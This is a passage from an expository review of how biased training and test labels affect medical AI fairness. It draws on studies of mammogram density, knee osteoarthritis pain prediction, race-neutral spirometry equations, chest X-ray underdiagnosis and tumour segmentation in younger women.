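| 40% of cases missed, group identifiable | 0.42 | 0.83 |
| 20% errors in each direction, group identifiable | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 40% of cases missed in 20% of patients, group not identifiable | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| 40% of cases missed in 80% of patients, group not identifiable | 0.48 | 0.74 |

When separability is low, the harm from faulty labels spreads to all patients. This mostly helps a small group with faulty labels, because the other patients' correct labels outweigh its own. A small group with correct labels is worse off, however, as the last row of the table shows.

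Researchers usually measure separability by training a second model to guess the group. They report its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than random guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. In *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023) measured separability for eleven pairings of a dataset with a characteristic such as age or sex. The AUC was 0.64 for sex in retinal photographs, 0.89 for skin type in skin photographs, and 0.94 and 0.95 for race in two collections of chest X-rays.

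They then relabelled 25% of one group's positive images as negative and trained ten disease classifiers for each pairing. They compared the accuracy of these classifiers on unaltered test data with that of classifiers trained on the original labels. Where separability was below 0.9, accuracy did not fall significantly in either group. Above 0.9, the affected group's accuracy fell further as separability increased, while the other group mostly kept its accuracy. The exception was one of the X-ray collections with patients grouped by sex, where the other group also lost accuracy. Jones and colleagues suspect that the network learned a separate rule for each sex and so had fewer examples for each.

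Low separability also helps explain why Ceccon and colleagues saw no significant change in the gap on Compas and Folktables when they altered one group's labels. The gap is a difference between the groups, so it can stay the same while predictions get worse for both.

A model can still distinguish groups after the column recording race or sex is deleted, if the rest of the data contains the same information. A network trained on biased labels can learn to use that information because group membership helps predict the labels. To measure how much group information their trained classifiers had encoded, Jones and colleagues froze all but the last layer and retrained that layer to predict the group. Classifiers trained on biased labels had encoded more group information when the images contained more of it. For classifiers trained on the original labels, they found no significant relationship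 between the two.

Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*. They trained networks to trace outlines in photographs of faces, after shrinking some of the women's outlines. As the share of women's outlines that were shrunk rose from 0% to 100%, a measure of the distance between men and women in the network's internal features rose from 0.10 to 0.29.

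### Why more data of the same kind does not help

A larger dataset reduces error from chance but doesn't correct the labels. In the first example, patients with a true risk of 0.7 have positive labels 42% of the time. In a sample of 100 such patients, the share of positive labels will usually be between 32% and 52%, so a model might occasionally flag them by luck. With 10,000 patients, the share will usually be between 41% and 43%, and the model will almost certainly miss them all. Even unlimited data would only produce the perfect model of the Oracle Test, which still reproduces the errors in the labels.

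More data does help when label errors are random. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, explains that if every label has the same chance of being flipped, the order of the candidate models by expected error stays the same. With 20% of labels flipped, a model that is wrong about 5% of patients disagrees with 23% of the labels, and one that is wrong about 10% disagrees with 26%. The better model still has the lower measured error, but the gap has shrunk from five percentage points to three, so it takes more data to detect.

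One-sided label errors can make the less accurate of two models score better. Suppose again that 100 patients have a true risk of 0.7 and the labels miss 40% of cases. A model that flags every patient is wrong about 30 of them, and a model that flags none is wrong about 70. Measured against the labels, however, the first model makes 58 mistakes and the second makes 42. Training therefore favours the worse model, and a larger sample makes this more likely.

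The first experiment in *More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky, 2022) used US census records, with a label for whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year. To simulate a target that this label understates for women, the researchers switched enough women's labels from negative to positive to match the share of positive labels among men. An algorithm designed to improve fairness then chose up to 200 people whose original labels would be added to the training data. As it added labels, the accuracy gap between men and women narrowed when measured against the original labels but widened when measured against the simulated target.

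The second experiment used 1,471 tweets, each rated for offensive language by about ten people. For each tweet, the researchers kept only the rating from the person most biased against African American English. As the training data grew, the model's accuracy on tweets in that dialect fell further behind its accuracy on the others, measured against reference labels from an earlier project. This is a deliberately extreme case, since a real project would rarely end up with the most biased rater for every tweet. The reference labels were themselves majority votes, although the raters who produced them had instructions to judge each tweet in context.

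A smaller dataset is sometimes better. When Vorontsov and Kadoury paired some brain scans with the wrong outlines, their network did far worse than when they deleted the same number of scans. More data helps with label bias if it contains information about the errors. For example, some correction methods use a sample of patients with verified diagnoses.

### Mammograms from three makes of scanner

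In *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025) examined how the effects of label bias depend on the affected group's size and separability. They used mammograms from EMBED, a collection from four hospitals. Radiologists grade breast density from A (mostly fatty tissue) to D (mostly dense). The researchers trained a network to distinguish grades C and D ("dense") from A and B ("not dense"), with equal numbers of images in each class.

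The groups were the three makes of scanner. Hologic machines produced 170,995 of the images (89.0%), GE machines 15,965 (8.3%) and Fujifilm machines 5,130 (2.7%). A network trained to recognise the make reached an AUC of 1.00. For comparison, the researchers also divided the images at random into three equal groups, which a network could not tell apart (AUC 0.50).

In each run they chose one group, selected 30% of its patients with grade C, and changed the labels on all of those patients' images from "dense" to "not dense". They left grade D alone because confusion between B and C is more plausible. In the formula, $m$ is about 0.28 and $f$ is zero, although the errors depend on the grade as well as the class.

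The network gives each image a score, and images that score above a cut-off count as dense. The researchers chose the cut-off that gave an overall false positive rate of 10% on a validation set, which is a set of images kept out of training for such decisions. They did this once with the original labels, which they assumed to be correct, and once with biased labels like those in the training data. The true positive rates below come from separate test images with the original labels.

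| Make with biased labels | Validation labels | Fujifilm | GE | Hologic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Clean | 0.923 | 0.914 | 0.915 |
| Fujifilm | Clean | 0.750 | 0.907 | 0.914 |
| Fujifilm | Biased | 0.728 | 0.904 | 0.910 |
| GE | Clean | 0.941 | 0.780 | 0.914 |
| GE | Biased | 0.931 | 0.726 | 0.901 |
| Hologic | Clean | 0.938 | 0.943 | 0.898 |
| Hologic | Biased | 0.844 | 0.828 | 0.518 |

When the biased labels were on Fujifilm images, Fujifilm's true positive rate fell from 0.923 to 0.750 even with clean validation labels, while the rates for the other makes hardly changed. Fujifilm's false positive rate also fell, from 0.069 to 0.013. Both drops would be expected if the network had lowered its scores for all Fujifilm images. The cut-off barely moved because over 97% of the images that determined it came from other scanners.

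Biased labels for Hologic lowered the model's scores for most of the dataset. When the cut-off was set on clean validation labels, it moved down too, and Hologic's true positive rate was 0.898, close to the original 0.915. GE's false positive rate rose from 0.170 to 0.228 even though its labels were correct, because its scores had dropped less than Hologic's and more of its images passed the lower cut-off.

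With biased validation labels, the same network's true positive rate for Hologic fell to 0.518 because the cut-off had changed. Many dense images in the validation set were now labelled "not dense", so each one that the network flagged counted as a false positive. At a cut-off that flagged 90% of dense images and 10% of the others, the measured false positive rate would be about 25%, judging by the dataset's overall proportions. The researchers' rule set a much higher cut-off to bring this down to 10%. There, the true false positive rate for Hologic was only 0.012, and most of the apparent false positives were correctly identified dense breasts.

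For Fujifilm the same effect was tiny, because its relabelled images made up less than 1% of the "not dense" class. A clean validation set therefore greatly helps a large group but does little for a small one, whose scores remain too low for a cut-off that suits the other groups. A separate cut-off for Fujifilm might have helped, but the researchers did not try one.

The random groups behaved as the averaging formula predicts. When one group had biased labels and the validation labels were clean, all three groups had true positive rates of 0.91, about the same as before. When the validation labels were biased, all three rates fell to about 0.83.

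When Stanley and colleagues examined the network's internal features, they found that dense images from all three makes had moved towards the "not dense" side, although the errors were in Hologic's labels. This does not fit the simple formula, because a network that can identify the make perfectly could learn a separate rule for each, leaving GE and Fujifilm unaffected. They suggest that the errors were so common in training that the network associated them with the whole dataset. This explanation is tentative because they looked only at the main direction of variation in the features. A network may not learn separate rules even when it can tell the groups apart, and the size of the affected group seems to matter.

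The experiment shows clearly how biased labels can change a model, but its numbers may not apply to real errors. The researchers introduced the bias artificially, in one direction and in only one amount. Scanner makes are also perfectly separable, unlike many groups of people. Jones and colleagues tested eleven pairings that involve groups of people, and the results support the role of separability, but the bias in those tests was also artificial.

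The cut-off matters in unaltered patient data. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, tested 117 chest X-ray models at two hospitals. Within each hospital, no model ranked images significantly better for one racial group than for another. At a shared cut-off, however, false positive rates differed significantly between groups for 107 of the models at one hospital and 54 at the other. The median differences were 12 and 6 extra false positives per 100 X-rays without the finding. Biased labels could produce this pattern by shifting one group's scores, but so could real differences between the patients, and the study does not identify the cause.

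## Can a disease scale drawn from one population miss disease in another?

The researchers who altered the mammogram labels knew which ones were wrong. An error built into a diagnostic scale is harder to find, because every doctor who applies the scale correctly repeats it. The Kellgren–Lawrence grade, which radiologists use to score osteoarthritis on knee X-rays, may contain such an error. It runs from 0 (no visible disease) to 4 (severe disease) and reflects signs such as bony spurs and a narrowed gap between the bones. Its inventors developed it in white British populations and published it in 1957.

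Black Americans report more knee pain than white Americans whose X-rays have the same grade. Stress, isolation or other causes outside the knee may make the same damage hurt more, or Black patients' knees may have damage that the grade leaves out. The explanation affects the choice of treatment, since surgery and physiotherapy act on the knee and psychological or social support does not.

Earlier research pointed to causes outside the knee, because the pain gap barely narrowed when researchers adjusted for the grade. But that reasoning works only if the grade measures damage equally well in both groups. If it omits a painful sign that is more common in Black patients, as the rule for the two-sign disease did in group B, the pain from that sign will seem to come from outside the knee.

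### Training on pain instead of the grade

The Science Writer's *A.I. Tool Narrows Pain Disparity for Black Patients with Knee Osteoarthritis* describes a 2021 study in which a team led by the computer scientist Emma Pierson tried to separate these explanations. The team changed the label, training a network to predict how much pain a patient reported, so it could pick up any painful damage visible in the X-ray, whether or not the grade includes it.

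The data came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a US study of people aged 45 to 79 who had knee osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. The team used data from 4,172 patients, with 36,369 observations, each covering one knee at one of five visits over four years. Patients' answers to questions about pain during activities such as straightening the knee were converted to a score from 0 (worst pain) to 100 (no pain). Before the analysis, the team set aside 1,295 patients, with 11,320 observations, for the final test. In that group, Black patients had severe pain in 58% of observations, compared with 38% for all patients.

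The network's only input was the X-ray. The team also trained it to predict the radiologists' grade and 18 other features they had scored, to steer it towards medically meaningful signs. The radiologists' labels therefore still had some influence, although the team chose the network's settings by how well it predicted pain.

To measure how much of the pain gap each severity score could account for, the team fitted a regression of pain on group membership and severity. In such a regression, the gap that remains is

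$$\text{remaining gap} = \Delta P - c\,\Delta S$$

where $\Delta P$ is the difference in average pain between the groups, $\Delta S$ is the difference in average severity, and $c$ is how much pain rises with severity among members of the same group. A severity score can shrink the gap only if it is related to pain within the groups and also differs between them.

| Groups compared | Pain gap in points | Gap after adjusting for the grade | Gap after adjusting for the network's score | Share the grade accounts for | Share the network accounts for |
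|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black and other patients | 10.6 | 9.7 | 6.1 | 9% | 43% |
| Income below and above $50,000 | 4.2 | 3.5 | 2.9 | 16% | 32% |
| Without and with a college degree | 5.3 | 4.9 | 3.7 | 8% | 30% |

The network accounted for 4.7 times as much of the racial gap as the grade did. The margin of error is wide, from 3.2 to 11.8 times, mostly because the grade accounted for so little of the gap. The network did more than measure the grade on a finer scale. When the team sorted the network's scores into five bins of the same sizes as the five grades, the bins matched the grades only 49% of the time and still accounted for 4.5 times as much of the racial gap.

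### Who would qualify for surgery

Surgeons are more likely to replace a knee with a high grade, although formal guidelines require only some evidence of damage on the X-ray. The team simulated a rule under which a knee qualifies if the patient has severe pain and the grade is 3 or 4, then replaced the grade with the network's binned score. The number of knees classed as having severe disease stayed the same, but the network ranked the knees differently. The share of Black patients' knees that qualified rose from 11% to 22%, and the share that had severe pain but did not qualify fell from 51% to 40%.

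Part of this increase may come from counting pain twice, because the new rule requires both severe pain and a high score from a network trained to predict pain. The simulation also doesn't show that the extra operations would help. *Preoperatively predicting failure to achieve the minimum clinically important difference* (2025) found no racial differences in who improved after a knee replacement at one medical centre. That is encouraging, but those patients had all qualified for surgery under existing practice, and the people who would newly qualify have less visible disease.

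African American patients are about 40% less likely than other patients to receive a knee replacement, according to Said Ibrahim, who researches health inequalities and did not work on the study (Health Policy Institute of Ohio, *using patient feedback in healthcare artificial intelligence could reduce health disparities*, 2021). He suggested that the new approach could help reduce the difference.

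### Is the pain in the knee?

The results don't fully support the claim by Jure Leskovec, one of the researchers, that "the pain is in the knee" (Stanford HAI, *A Better Measuring Stick*, 2021). He argues that a network could not have predicted the pain from an X-ray if its cause lay elsewhere, but an X-ray can contain clues to pain other than joint damage. More than half of the racial gap in pain also remained after adjusting for the network's score. Grote and Keeling (2022), in *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning*, object that the study assumes causes inside the knee without giving a causal explanation.

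Part of the difficulty is deciding whether the label should measure pain or joint damage. Kelli Allen, who studies racial differences in osteoarthritis pain, told The Science Writer that self-reports will always be the best way to measure pain. But they are only a proxy for joint damage. If stress added five points to the pain that Black patients report from equally damaged knees, their reports would be accurate about pain but would overstate the damage by five points. Replacing spending with illness as the label for health need raised a similar question.

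A network could learn those five points if it could tell a patient's race from the image. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to do this on several kinds of X-ray and got AUCs between 0.91 and 0.99. Body-mass index, disease labels and bone density did not explain the result, and the networks still did better than chance on badly degraded images. The X-rays were of chests, necks and hands, so how well a network can tell race from a knee X-ray is still unknown.

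Pierson's team checked for this problem by adding race, income and education to a regression of pain on the network's score. The coefficient on the score fell only from 0.94 to 0.83. This rules out a network that only guesses race, because differences between its scores within a racial group would then be unrelated to pain, but it doesn't rule out one that detects both damage and race. Such a network could add a fixed amount to every Black patient's score, which would leave $c$ unchanged but increase $\Delta S$. If it could identify race perfectly, it could account for the whole gap, whatever the gap's cause.

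In another, more informative experiment, the team retrained the network without any Black patients. They compared it with networks trained on five mixed sets of the same size, made by removing randomly chosen non-Black patients instead. The network trained without Black patients reduced the racial gap by 2.3 times as much as the grade did, while those trained on the mixed sets reduced it by an average of 4.9 times as much.

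The team concluded that diverse training data helps, presumably because some painful signs are rare in white patients. But a network can learn that being Black predicts more pain only if its training data includes Black patients, so the experiment cannot separate the two explanations for the improvement. The 2.3, about a fifth of the racial gap, is better evidence for causes in the knee, because a learned link between being Black and reporting pain can't explain it. Other traits visible in an X-ray, such as body weight, might still contribute, though the network predicted pain better than the grade did within every weight category the team examined.

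A network could also take a shortcut by identifying the hospital from traces on its images, if some hospitals treat more patients in pain. Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, warn more generally that networks may take shortcuts when predicting patients' outcomes from X-rays, and urge careful preparation of the images. Pierson's team had checked for a hospital shortcut by training networks on four of the study's five recruitment sites and testing them on the fifth, where a memorised link between site and pain would not help. On average, those networks accounted for 31% of the racial gap, which is most of the earlier 43%, while the grade accounted for 7%.

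### What the network might be detecting

The researchers could not say which features of the knee the network used. Masking parts of the image showed that its predictions depended mostly on the area around the joint, as a doctor would expect. Amanda Nelson, an arthritis researcher, told The Science Writer that the network might be detecting places where bone is starting to harden just below the cartilage.

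Radiologists had scored that kind of hardening, along with spurs, cysts and narrowing. When the team controlled for all 19 recorded features, the relationship between the network's score and pain did not weaken. But apart from narrowing, radiologists had scored the additional features only in patients who reached at least grade 2 in one knee during the study. The team entered zero for everybody else. For patients who never reached that grade, the network may therefore have been using signs that radiologists know well but had not recorded. That would still be a useful discovery, but scoring more features might be enough to fix the problem.

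Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), which shows soft tissue, was available for 22% of the observations, and radiologists had graded the cartilage, the meniscus and abnormalities in the bone marrow. A summary that reduced their readings to ten yes-or-no answers accounted for 2% of the racial gap in this subset, while the network's score from an ordinary X-ray accounted for 52%. The network could have detected cartilage and meniscal damage, since Alkhatatbeh, Alkhatatbeh and colleagues (2026), in *Standard knee radiographs enable deep learning inference*, inferred both from X-rays. But if such damage were the main cause of the gap, the MRI readings should have accounted for more than 2%, unless the summary was too crude.

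Later visits provide the best evidence that the network found something physical. Among patients with the same initial pain, a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 1.5 times the odds of severe pain at follow-up. A worse score also predicted a worsening of the Kellgren–Lawrence grade among patients who started with the same grade. That result does not depend on patients' reports of pain, though the effect was only 0.07 standard deviations.

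Overall, the network explained 16% of the variation in pain between observations, and the grade explained 10%. The finding about groups can still hold because many individual differences in pain can average out, but the low figure makes the score a weak guide to any one patient. Grote and Keeling also speculate that the network may work better for Black patients than for white ones. They would accept such a network if the diagnoses that doctors reach with its help are fair.

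### Evidence from other patients

The team said its findings needed testing in independent populations, and no replication seems to have been published so far. Knee research relies heavily on one source, the Osteoarthritis Initiative. *Promises and limitations of deep learning for predicting knee osteoarthritis progression* (2026) reviewed 33 studies that predict how the disease develops, and 97% of them had trained their models on that source's data. Only 27% had tested their models on outside data.

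A suitable dataset now exists. *Emory Knee Radiograph Dataset* (Price, Adleberg and colleagues, 2024) describes X-rays from 83,011 patients, 40% of them Black, at four hospitals. Average knee pain, on a scale from 0 to 10, was 4.7 for Black patients and 3.6 for white patients. These scores come from routine care and are cruder than the questionnaire in the original study.

*Racial disparities in pain and total knee arthroplasty across knee osteoarthritis phenotypes* (Alkhatatbeh, Alkhatatbeh and colleagues, 2026) sorted 20,030 patients with osteoarthritis from the Emory data into three clusters by age, grade, pain and other illnesses. In one cluster, the average pain score was 8.1, the average grade was 2.5, and 54% of patients were Black. In another, patients were older, the average pain score was 4.0, the average grade was 2.9, and 29% were Black. Patients in the high-pain cluster were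 less likely to later have a knee replacement, even after adjustment for grade, pain, age, sex and race.

The clustering confirms that pain and grade often disagree, and that Black patients more often have pain the grade does not reflect. It cannot explain why, because it used no information from the X-rays beyond the grade. The grades came from a network trained to reproduce the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, so they probably also miss any sign that the scale omits.

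### Separate standards for lung function

The worry with the knee is that doctors apply one population's scale to everybody. In lung medicine, the dispute has instead been over whether to give each race its own standard. In a spirometry test, a patient breathes out as hard as possible into a machine that measures the total volume and how much comes out in the first second. Doctors treat a result as abnormal if it falls in the lowest 5% of those expected for healthy non-smokers of the same age, sex and height.

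In 2012, the Global Lung Function Initiative published equations that also took race into account. They drew on data from 74,187 healthy people in 33 countries, and the Black participants had lower lung function on average. A Black patient could therefore have a lower result than a white patient and still count as normal. The initiative later fitted new equations to the same data without using race, giving more weight to under-represented groups.

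In *Global, Race-Neutral Reference Equations and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation*, Moffett, Bowerman and colleagues (2023) applied both versions to tests from 8,431 patients at one medical centre.

| Diagnosis | Black patients, race-specific | Black patients, race-neutral | White patients, race-specific | White patients, race-neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restriction (the lungs hold too little air) | 26.8% | 37.5% | 22.6% | 18.0% |
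| Obstruction (air leaves too slowly) | 19.9% | 19.5% | 23.9% | 25.1% |
| Low results that fit neither pattern | 3.2% | 6.5% | 8.7% | 4.0% |

The patients' lungs were the same under both standards, but a model trained on these diagnoses would learn that restriction is slightly more common in Black patients under one and about twice as common under the other. The rate of obstruction hardly changed because doctors diagnose it from the ratio of the two measurements, and a difference that affects both tends to cancel. Even in the race-neutral column, a diagnosis of restriction also requires a total lung capacity below a limit that came from white people only.

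The American Thoracic Society recommended the race-neutral equations in 2023. *Pediatric Pulmonology Year in Review 2024* (2025) explains that genetic ancestry contributes to differences in lung function, but that race is a poor substitute for ancestry and that environmental exposures matter too. If pollution or poverty has damaged a group's lungs, a separate standard for that group treats the damage as normal. Specialists seem to favour the change. In *Current Practices and Preferences Regarding Race and Spirometry Interpretation*, a small US survey from 2026, 64% preferred race-neutral equations and 9% preferred race-specific ones.

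*Examining discordance in spirometry reference equations* (2025) is more doubtful and calls the long-term effects uncertain at best. It cites a study of nearly 370,000 people in which race-specific and race-neutral equations predicted deaths about equally well within each racial group, but the race-neutral equations produced more false positives among Black people. The paper's own analysis found a false positive rate of 15% for restriction, but it counted the race-specific diagnoses as correct, which is the point in dispute.

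Switching equations lowered almost every Black patient's standardised score by a similar amount, so the order of patients within the group barely changed. Equal prediction within each group therefore does not show which equation is better. It is more relevant to compare Black and white people with the same measured lung function. *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients* (2025) cites research in which low lung function was similarly related to mortality across racial and ethnic groups, which favours a common standard.

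The best cut-off also depends on the consequences of the diagnosis. Moffett and colleagues point out that a lower reading can support a Black worker's claim that a job damaged their lungs, but it can also disqualify them from a job that requires a lung test.

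## How much of the accuracy gap in medical imaging comes from the labels?

In the knee study, the researchers suspected that a particular scale was at fault, and they had patients' reports of pain to use instead. More often, researchers know only that a model makes more mistakes for one group. Faulty labels are one possible cause, and the remedy depends on what the cause is.

| Cause of the gap | Example | What should reduce it |
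|---|---|---|
| Labels | Software misreads radiologists' reports more often for one group | Correcting the labels |
| Harder images | Dense breast tissue hides the edge of a tumour | Better scans or better models |
| Case mix | One group's patients are younger or less ill | Comparing similar patients, or changing the cut-off |
| Shortcuts | A model recognises a collapsed lung by the drain that doctors insert to treat it | Training on images without the clue |

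Several causes can contribute to an accuracy gap at once. Faulty labels can affect the measured gap twice, because the model learns from them and researchers score the model against them.

### Missed disease in chest X-rays

In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained networks on three public collections totaling 707,626 chest X-rays. An X-ray is labeled "no finding" if its record lists none of the diseases the collection covers. The researchers measured the underdiagnosis rate, which is how often a model predicted "no finding" for patients whose labels listed a disease.

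In MIMIC-CXR, a collection from a Boston hospital, the rate was higher for women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes. But in a National Institutes of Health collection, men and patients over 80 had the highest rates, though few of its patients were over 80.

The models usually raised fewer false alarms in the groups where they missed disease more often. Random label noise would tend to increase both kinds of error, so Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues concluded that the models were selectively underdiagnosing these groups.

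*Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* (Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker, 2022) objects that a difference in case mix could produce the same pattern. In CheXpert, a Stanford dataset, the label "no finding" applied to 7% of white women over 40 and 21% of Black women under 40. Suppose a model can tell these groups apart, and an X-ray would justify a 30% chance of "no finding" for a white woman over 40. The higher base rate multiplies the odds by about 3.5, so the same X-ray would justify a 60% chance for a Black woman under 40. With a cut-off of 50%, the model would declare only the younger woman healthy. It would miss more disease in her group and raise fewer false alarms there, even if every label were correct.

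The base rates might themselves be wrong, if doctors overlooked disease in young Black women.

Bernhardt and colleagues also criticised how the models were tested. The test images were a random sample of the same collections, so their labels would share any bias in the training labels. A model that copied the doctors' mistakes could look fair, while one that detected disease the doctors had missed would be marked wrong. Bernhardt and colleagues claimed only that the experiment could not show whether the models were fair. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had acknowledged that their labels might contain doctors' biases. They also argued that missing more disease in one group harms that group even if the disease is rarer there. That is true, but the remedy depends on the cause. Resampling the data or changing the cut-off can deal with case mix, whereas biased labels need replacing.

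### Comparing similar patients

Later studies suggest case mix explains some of the gaps. Lotfinia and colleagues found that false positive rates differed significantly by type of insurance for 116 of their 117 chest X-ray models. When they compared patients of similar ages, that number fell to 18. Differences are harder to detect in the smaller groups this comparison used, but the typical gap was also close to what chance would produce.

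Pooling patients from different hospitals can also create a gap. Across all the test patients, 40 of the models ranked images significantly better for some racial groups than for others, but none did so within either of the two hospitals that recorded race. Those hospitals had different racial mixes, so the pooled gap may be a difference between hospitals.

Harder images therefore probably don't explain most of the racial gap in chest X-rays. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* also found similar ranking scores on CheXpert, with AUCs for "no finding" of 0.87 for white patients and 0.88 for Asian and Black patients. But the racial gap in false positives remained significant for 88 models when Lotfinia and colleagues compared patients of similar ages, from the same hospital, whose X-rays were taken from the same direction. Among patients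 under 40 in Boston, the models typically detected 50% of findings in Hispanic patients, with a false positive rate of 13%, and 70% in white patients, with a false positive rate of 28%. Lower scores for Hispanic patients would explain both differences, but the study does not show whether faulty labels lowered them.

Age is different. Within hospitals, 64 of the models ranked images significantly better for some age groups than for others, and changing the cut-off cannot remove that kind of gap.

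Some gaps may have little to do with demographics. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) used software to find groups of X-rays on which a model performed differently. The share of enlarged hearts that the model detected ranged from 10% to 98% across these groups, a wider range than across groups defined by patients' records. If one demographic group has more X-rays of a difficult type, the model's overall accuracy for that group will be lower.

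### Who labelled the X-rays

Few of the labels in the main public chest X-ray collections came from a doctor labelling the image for research. *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography* (Matsuo, Nishio and colleagues, 2026) describes how these collections were made.

| Collection | Source of the disease labels |
|---|---|
| ChestX-ray14 (National Institutes of Health) | Software searched radiologists' reports for keywords |
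| CheXpert (Stanford) | Software applied rules to the reports, and radiologists labelled a test set of 500 examinations |
| MIMIC-CXR (Boston) | Researchers extract their own labels from the reports |
| PadChest (Spain) | Radiologists supplied about 27% of the labels and a network supplied the rest |
| VinDr-CXR (Vietnam) | Radiologists labelled every image |

Developers had checked the extraction software's overall accuracy, but Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues noted in 2021 that nobody had explored its accuracy for different groups of patients, and warned that it could be a large source of bias. Bernhardt and colleagues cite a comparison with radiologists' labels in which CheXpert's software scored only 0.76 for "no finding", where 1 means no errors. These errors could cause substantial bias, but an overall score doesn't show whether they are more common in one group.

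Khosravi, Khosravi and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation Models Fail to Close Fairness Gaps in Medical AI*, came close to testing this directly. They trained models on 243,331 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, first with labels that CheXpert's software had extracted from the radiology reports, then with labels that a large language model had extracted from the same reports. With the new labels, a standard network's gap in false positive rates between Black and white patients fell by 24%, from 7.1 to 5.4 percentage points. For two other models, the gap fell by 18% and 19%. Gaps between men and women fell by an average of 26%, and gaps between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80 fell by 35% to 46%.

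This suggests that poor extraction accounts for around a fifth of the racial gap, but the estimate is rough. The original gap of 7.1 points had a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way, which is as large as the improvement. If the team also used the new labels for testing, some of the improvement may come from the measurement rather than the models. Even if a language model extracts everything in a report correctly, the labels will still omit whatever the radiologist missed.

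*From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) concludes that label noise is probably not a major cause of the gaps in CheXpert, because radiologists disagreed about equally often for different groups (9.3% for men and 8.8% for younger patients, for example). This is reasonable evidence against a difference in random noise, but it is little evidence about label bias, because radiologists can agree on a mistake.

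### A model trained without disease labels

*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied CheXzero, a model trained to match X-rays from MIMIC-CXR with their written reports. Its training used no disease labels, so errors by the software that extracts labels from reports could not have affected it.

In MIMIC-CXR, CheXzero still missed disease more often in women, younger patients and Black patients. Underdiagnosis rates for women aged 18 to 40 and women over 80 differed by about 20 percentage points. The researchers also tested it on 48 findings in PadChest, using images that doctors had labelled by hand. The share of cases it missed differed between men and women by more than 5 points for 31 findings, and the largest difference was 24.1 points. The share differed between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over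 80 by more than 20 points for 45 findings.

Yang and colleagues then compared CheXzero with three radiologists on 666 X-rays from CheXpert's test set. CheXzero was about as accurate as the radiologists, or better, on three conditions, but its gaps by age, sex and race were larger than theirs on all three. The study's p-values, one of them around $10^{-206}$, are far smaller than 666 images can justify.

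Radiologists labelled these test images, so extraction errors cannot explain the gaps. Bias in the original reports still could, because CheXzero learned from them. The comparison also favours the radiologists, because any mistakes they share with the radiologists who supplied the reference labels, such as a tendency to overlook disease in one group, count as correct answers.

The choice of model also affects the accuracy gap. In *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, models built on a general-purpose chest X-ray network had substantially larger gaps by sex and race than a network trained on CheXpert. Their performance in detecting fluid around the lungs was 10.7% to 11.6% lower for Black patients than the average across groups. Faulty test labels alone are unlikely to explain why one model has a much larger gap than another.

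### Tumour outlines in younger women

Researchers studying breast scans have measured the effect of labels more directly, because one collection, MAMA-MIA, has two labels for every image. It contains MRI scans from 1,506 patients with breast cancer. Each scan has one tumour outline by an expert radiologist and another by a network trained on different data.

Parikh, Das and Feragen (2025), in *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation*, used both sets of outlines to investigate why models trace tumours less accurately in younger women. They measured accuracy with the Dice score. If $P$ is the region that the model marks and $L$ is the region in the label, then

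$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\,|P \cap L|}{|P| + |L|}$$

A score of 1 means the regions match exactly, and 0 means they don't overlap. The machine-made outlines matched the experts' outlines less closely for younger women, scoring above 0.8 about 70% as often as those for older women.

The researchers trained a series of networks on equal numbers of women from three age groups. The table gives the average scores for the youngest and oldest groups.

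| Training labels | Test labels | Aged 40 or under | Aged 55 or over | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Expert | 0.730 | 0.770 | 0.040 |
| Expert, but machine-made for younger women's clearest cases | Expert | 0.732 | 0.774 | 0.042 |
| Expert, but machine-made for older women's clearest cases | Expert | 0.730 | 0.787 | 0.057 |
| Expert, with equal numbers of hard cases in each age group | Expert | 0.732 | 0.768 | 0.036 |
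| Machine-made | Expert | 0.680 | 0.746 | 0.066 |

The first row shows a gap of 0.040 with no machine-made labels involved, so those labels cannot be its cause. Training on machine-made labels widened the gap to 0.066. By this measure, these labels account for about 40% of the gap in the last row.

Parikh and colleagues used the swaps in the second and third rows to test whether the original gap came from sensitivity to label quality. They concluded that it did not, but the test was weak. They replaced only outlines that two experts had rated as good and that closely matched the expert versions, so the labels hardly changed. Swapping the older women's labels also widened the gap by 43%, which is hard to call negligible. But the share of women with a score above 0.8 hardly changed.

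Balancing the number of hard cases made little difference either. The researchers suggest that hard cases in younger women are hard in a different way. Younger women's tumours were 66% larger on average and varied more in size, and their denser breast tissue can obscure a tumour's edges. This explanation is plausible, but no experiment isolated any of these features.

Dense tissue makes outlining harder for experts too. If their outlines are less accurate for younger women, some of the 0.040 could still be label bias, which the study can't detect because it treats the experts' outlines as correct. Each gap is also uncertain, with a standard error of about 0.016 implied by the spread of the scores. Comparisons between networks are somewhat more precise because they involve the same women.

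### The biased ruler

When Parikh and colleagues scored the network from the first row against the machine-made outlines instead, its gap rose from 0.040 to 0.056. The predictions were identical, so the 40% increase came entirely from the test labels. They call this the "biased ruler" effect and warn that it could hide unfairness, but here it made the unfairness look larger.

It can do either. In a 2026 experiment with photographs of faces, Parikh and colleagues shrank some of the women's outlines and measured the gap between men and women with a similar overlap score.

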